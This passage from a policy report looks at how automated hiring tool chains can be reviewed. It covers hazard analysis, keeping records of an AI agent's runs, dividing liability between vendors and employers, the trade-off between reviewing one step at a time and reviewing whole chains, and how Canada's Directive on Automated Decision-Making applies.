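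1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. A loss might be that a capable applicant misses an interview for a reason unrelated to the job. A condition that could lead to it is that a later step relies on a form that doesn't match the CV.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The recruiter gives the search some keywords and gets 100 names, but learns nothing about the other 600 people.
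3. They ask how each action could do harm. It might not happen when it should, happen when it shouldn't, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or last too long.
4. They work out what could cause each of these.

Applying the third stage to the search reveals four possible faults. The company may fail to rerun the search after applicants correct their forms, run it on a form that has lost a paragraph, or run it before the corrected forms come back. The list may also stop at 100 names when the next 50 people are just as suitable. Asking why the recruiter accepts such a list could reveal a simple cause, such as a screen that doesn't show how many people matched, which the company could fix without replacing any tool.

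The analysis needs no data on applicants, so a company could do it before using the chain. For the same reason, it can't show how often anything goes wrong or to whom. It also depends on the analysts' imagination. In aviation, analysts can check their lists against records of past accidents, but nobody keeps similar records of good applicants who were missed.

### Recording what an agent did

With an AI agent, the reviewer may not be able to map the exits until the work is over, so they need a record of the whole run. The record should include the instruction, the versions of the model and its tools, every file the agent opened, every search with the number of results, and every message the agent sent.

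If the agent in the earlier example stopped after about 400 applications, anyone could compare the files it had opened with the list of applicants and find the other 600. But the agent may not have used every file it opened. If it called another company's search tool, its record might contain only the 100 names the tool returned.

The record also has to cover all the work on a vacancy, not just one conversation. If a recruiter splits the work into separate requests, putting the same vacancy number on every log would be enough to join them. The combined record would contain personal information about 1,000 people, so the company would have to balance the need to keep it for review against its duty to delete it.

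### Who could bring this together

Only the employer sees both the applications that arrive and the people it hires, so it is the obvious party to lead a review, but it shouldn't necessarily carry all the responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may arise from how suppliers' technologies interact and appear only once a customer uses them. It proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew and could control, while leaving the customer primarily responsible.

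Sharma and Molamohammadi would put much of this into contracts. Before buying, an employer would agree with its vendors on who fixes which kinds of fault, how quickly and at whose expense, and who is liable when a combination of tools causes harm. Vendors would also have to disclose which definition of fairness each tool is designed to meet, since a parser that ignores group membership and a ranking tool that equalises selection rates may work against each other. Sharma and Molamohammadi acknowledge that these proposals are untested. A large employer could probably insist on such terms, but a company that hires five people a year would have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

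Regulators could help small employers by requiring vendors to supply a test copy of each tool and counts in a standard format. An outside auditor could then run matched applications through the most common combinations of tools.

### The case for reviewing one step at a time

With step-by-step review, a vendor knows what it has to test, and a regulator knows whom to fine if the test was inadequate. It also costs less than reviewing every chain. A market with 50 parsers, 50 search tools and 50 scheduling tools has 150 products to test but 125,000 possible chains. A vendor whose parser passes once can use the certificate with every customer, and the supplier of a tool that only books rooms doesn't have to study how its customers hire.

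Reviewing steps can also reveal faults that a total conceals, such as the parser's gap in the invented chain.

Each employer uses only one or a few of the 125,000 chains, so nobody has to test them all. An employer can also count its own applicants at little cost if its tools share an identifier. The argument about cost is therefore weaker than it looks. Mapping the chain and counting applicants would be a reasonable minimum for any employer that screens automatically. Testing with matched applications and advancing some applicants at random make sense mainly for employers that hire in large numbers.

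Certificates could remain useful if they stated the conditions under which the tools were tested. A parser's certificate might give its error rate for each common layout and its results when paired with several popular search tools. The employer could then see whether its own chain resembled the tests. Trivial tools need little attention in a whole-chain review, because the map would show that no later step depends on them.

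Clear duties are the hardest advantage to match. No vendor is responsible for what its parser and another company's search do together, although it can clearly be responsible for the parser itself. Widder and Nafus cite research suggesting that modular programs may be easier to repair, but that errors can come from the connections between modules. Somebody has to be responsible for those connections, probably the employer unless a law or contract names another party.

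The two kinds of review answer different questions, so a company that can afford both should do both. If it can afford only one, counting applicants at every step would give it much of the benefit of each.

### Starting from the decision in Canada

Most of the rules described so far start from a tool and cover it if it has enough influence, but Canada's federal government starts from the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, not private employers. It took effect in 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020.

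Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department first asks whether it is making an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Appointing someone to the public service is an example. If so, the directive covers any automated system, whether or not it uses AI, that makes or supports the decision "at any point". This includes a system that makes an intermediate decision in a series, even if an official has the final word.

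If a federal department used the invented chain, the results would probably be as follows.

| Tool | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Unclear | Checking for empty fields is clerical, but the parser also supplies the text that the search uses |
| Credential check | Depends on the requirement | A clear rule set by law is outside the directive, but criteria that someone at the department devised are inside |
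| Database search | Yes | It filters candidates, with or without AI |
| AI summaries | Yes | The guide lists summaries that help officials decide eligibility |
| Scheduling tool | Probably not | It doesn't assess anyone |

This covers both a plain keyword search and a purely factual summary, which are difficult cases under the EU's draft guidelines. The parser is still a problem because the guide excludes clerical tasks "such as checking that all mandatory fields are filled in", and that check removes 200 applicants from the chain.

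Once the directive applies, it also focuses on individual systems. Departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that uses 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions to set the impact level of "an automated decision system". A department with four tools could presumably complete four questionnaires without ever assessing the chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that a human must make the final decision at the two highest impact levels, and that the directive may extend to AI agents. As the hiring evidence shows, a final human decision does little for people whom earlier steps have already removed.

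The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed changes that would have come closer to addressing the problem. Departments would be asked how serious the impact would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone. They would also record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct faults. Before a department started using a system, a senior official would approve a summary of how it meets the requirements.

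Little is known about how well the directive works. Departments have to publish their assessments, but an article in The Conversation counted only 18 while Parliament was considering a broader AI bill. Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "and some are". In 2025 a Treasury Board official told reporters that there was no "full and complete list" of AI uses across government (Global News, 2025).

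The government published its first register of AI systems that November. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that it listed 409 systems from 42 institutions. Many of these don't contribute to administrative decisions, so dividing the 18 assessments by 409 would not give a compliance rate. The register has one row for each system. The paper found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output, and that entries mentioning connections to other software often leave out how work passes between the system and that software. A reader could therefore learn that a department uses one tool to extract text and another to sort cases, but not whether both affect the same applicant.

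New York City's law requires audits of the tool itself, and few employers there have published them either. Canada's directive covers government departments and New York's law covers mostly private companies, so the two records aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that broad coverage achieves little unless someone checks whether organisations carry out the reviews. No published figures show whether people affected by decisions under Canada's directive fare better than they would have without it.
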